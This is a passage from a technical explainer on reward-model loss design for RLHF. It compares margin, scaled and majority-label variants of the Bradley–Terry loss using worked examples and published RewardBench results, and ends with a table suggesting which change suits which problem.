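An added margin m makes the loss demand a larger lead. For a judgment in favour of the first response, the loss becomes −ln σ(g − m), which pulls the gap up with weight σ(m − g). A judgment for the second response pulls it down with weight σ(m + g). For a pair with win rate p, the gradient weight is

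pσ(m − g) − (1 − p)σ(m + g)

and at zero gap this is (2p − 1)σ(m). Without a margin σ(0) is one half, which gives the usual p − ½. Since σ(m) is always below 1, a margin can at most double a pair's initial pull.

Giving every pair the same margin increases all the initial pulls by the same factor but raises the targets unevenly. A margin of 1 raises the target from 4.60 to 5.59 for a 99% pair, from 1.39 to 2.15 for an 80% pair, and from 0.20 to 0.37 for a 55% pair. The 99% pair's target rises the most in absolute terms but the least in proportion, so its ratio to the other targets shrinks.

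Margins that grow with the rated strength of a preference can increase the dominance of near-unanimous pairs. Suppose annotators rate the preferred response "much better" in the 99% pair, which gets a margin of 3, and "slightly better" in the 55% pair, which gets a margin of 1. The ratio of the pairs' initial pulls rises from 9.8 without margins to 12.8. If the 55% pair has no margin, the ratio is 18.7.

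The table shows how different margins affect the spelling data, assuming all judgments on a pair use the same margin. A positive lead means the order is wrong.

| Margin, 99% pair | Margin, 80% pair | Margin, close pair | Lead of the corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.41 |

In the fourth row, the annotators consider correct spelling a big improvement and an extra example a small one, and the reversal gets much worse. In the last row, they think the example matters more, and the model ranks the close pair correctly by a wide margin. Strength ratings can therefore help when they measure how much people care about a difference, which win rates don't measure, but they do harm when annotators call a difference large just because it is obvious.

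The preference strength can also go outside the logarithm, as a weight on the whole loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) calls this the scaled Bradley–Terry loss and compares it to sampling the strongly rated pairs more often. The weighting leaves each pair's target gap unchanged. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the spelling data, the wrong lead grows to 0.53, because the close pair now counts for even less relative to the others.

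The two versions also weight correct and incorrect rankings differently. When the model ranks a "much better" pair correctly by 3, the gradient weight is 0.50 under the margin loss and 0.14 under the scaled loss. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly by 3, the weights are 1.00 and 2.86. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin loss stays high on correct predictions and may move the model away from them. But its gradient on a pair always widens a correct gap that is below the margin, so any such harm would have to come from updates on other pairs that share features with it.

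### Training on majority labels

The most extreme way to limit near-unanimous comparisons is to ignore the size of majorities and record a 51% pair and a 100% pair alike as a win for the preferred response. Both pairs then have a gradient weight of one half when the reward gap is zero. Both also have an infinite target gap, so training needs some other limit on the rewards.

Ge and colleagues prove that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency for essentially any loss that never decreases as the rejected response's score rises relative to the chosen one's. With the logistic loss, if some coefficients agree with every majority, multiplying them by a large enough number brings the total loss as close to zero as we like. Any ranking that contradicts a majority has a loss of at least ln 2 on that pair, so its total loss can't get as low. In the spelling data, the model gets all three pairs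 right after just one training step.

Every linear rule based only on majority directions can contradict a unanimous preference, and so fail Pareto optimality. To prove this, Ge and colleagues construct a set of majorities that are consistent with each other but that no linear reward can reproduce, so the rule has to contradict at least one of them. Whichever ranking it chooses, there is a population with exactly the same majorities in which everyone agrees on a preference that the ranking contradicts. The rule can't avoid this because its input doesn't include the sizes of the majorities.

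With separate scores the picture is better. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, study the likelihood

Σ ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), over all pairs in which most people prefer i to j

and show that it ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of other responses that each one beats by majority. This follows from the Borda result, since a response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats once every win rate is 0 or 1. In the three-player game, player 1 beats two opponents and player 2 beats one, so the order is right.

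Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary reward models work well. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the ordinary loss and the majority loss are the same. But a single label records one person's opinion, which may differ from the majority's. If 55% of people prefer the first response, 45% of such labels favor the second. Under the theorem, the model therefore follows the recorded labels, which may not be what most people want. In a model with shared features, single labels on similar pairs also combine into win rates, so the reversals that win rates cause return.

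Collecting several votes per pair reduces the noise, but slowly. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, the majority of three votes will favor the other 43% of the time. Recording only the majority also gives a 2–1 vote the same weight as a 3–0 vote and makes the model overconfident, as in the PersonalLLM experiment described earlier.

### Experiments with margins

Margins became well known through Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, and the reward model's loss used a larger margin for stronger ratings. Meta reported a small gain in accuracy, mainly on pairs with clearly different responses, while a larger margin slightly reduced accuracy on the most similar pairs. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because its benefit had diminished as the dataset grew.

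Wang and colleagues compared the losses on one dataset. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and the researchers combined the three most similar ratings into a strength of 1, 2 or 3. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
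|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The margin loss matched the ordinary one on average, and the scaled loss did better. When training instead started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss averaged 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. The starting model scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

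These differences are small, and the researchers picked each reported model from several checkpoints by its RewardBench score, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. They had also removed the 10% of pairs with the widest spread of ratings, and the 22% whose combined rating was zero because annotators disagreed about which response was better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about close comparisons.

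Xie and colleagues used rating differences as margins on 80,000 pairs from a mixture of datasets. For gemma-2b-it, average accuracy fell from 72.25% to 71.23% with the margin inside the loss and rose to 72.53% with the rating difference as a weight. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 74.15% with the margin and 74.84% with the weight, compared with a published baseline of 75.24% or a corrected one of 74.70%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the margins led the models to overfit noisy ratings.

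Chat-Hard is the most relevant RewardBench category here because it contrasts good responses with slightly better ones. Putting the margin inside the loss lowered Chat-Hard accuracy by 2.9 points for gemma-2b-it, 2.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 1.8 for the 70B model trained from scratch. Accuracy rose only in the run that started from the helpfulness model, by 0.9 points. This fits Meta's finding about similar pairs, but people don't necessarily split 55 to 45 on responses of similar quality, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

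Newer methods compute the margin instead of asking annotators for it. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for role-playing chatbots. Its margin is how poorly the model's own word predictions fit the rejected response, minus how poorly they fit the chosen one. A pair gets a large margin when the model would have been much more likely to write the chosen response.

They report a 13% improvement over the ordinary loss in ranking preferences. However, the margin may account for only part of that improvement, because the full method also expands the training data by using the reward model to score and filter unlabelled pairs and other language models to rewrite the weakest ones. The formula as written adds up surprise over every word, so a rejected response gets a larger margin just for being long. The method also gives the most weight to preferences that already match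 the model's probabilities, which could reinforce its existing mistakes.

Mohri and Zhong prove that, for models that give near-identical responses nearly equal scores, a low loss can guarantee a good ranking only with a margin. They reject a fixed margin because it would force the model to score responses differently even when they mean the same thing. Their margin grows with the distance in meaning between the responses. In tests on two preference datasets, the resulting language model had a win rate of 58.5% in head-to-head comparisons of generated text.

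This could worsen the problem that Xie and colleagues found, since responses that are far apart already produce the largest gradients. Mohri and Zhong also suggest smaller margins for controversial pairs, to reduce the harm DPO can do when people's preferences differ. Smaller margins would keep training from separating responses on which people are divided, but they would also reduce the influence of close comparisons relative to near-unanimous ones.

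### Which change suits which problem

| What the checks show | Suitable change | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated judgments show that extreme win rates reverse close pairs | Target cap, starting around 0.95 | Unanimous pairs with small feature differences |
| Each pair has one label, and the gaps keep growing | One-sided gap clipping, or label smoothing | Gradients should be zero past the limit |
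| The drift penalty has little effect on unanimous pairs | Squared loss with a finite target | Results still depend on which pairs people compare |
| The developer has chosen majority rule, and each pair has many votes | Majority labels | Reversed unanimous pairs and overconfidence |
| Annotators can say reliably how much a difference matters | Strength as a weight, or as a margin | Accuracy on close pairs |
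| The reversal persists under a least-squares fit and a moderate cap | More judgments on the close pair, or better features | Whether any coefficients satisfy all the majorities |
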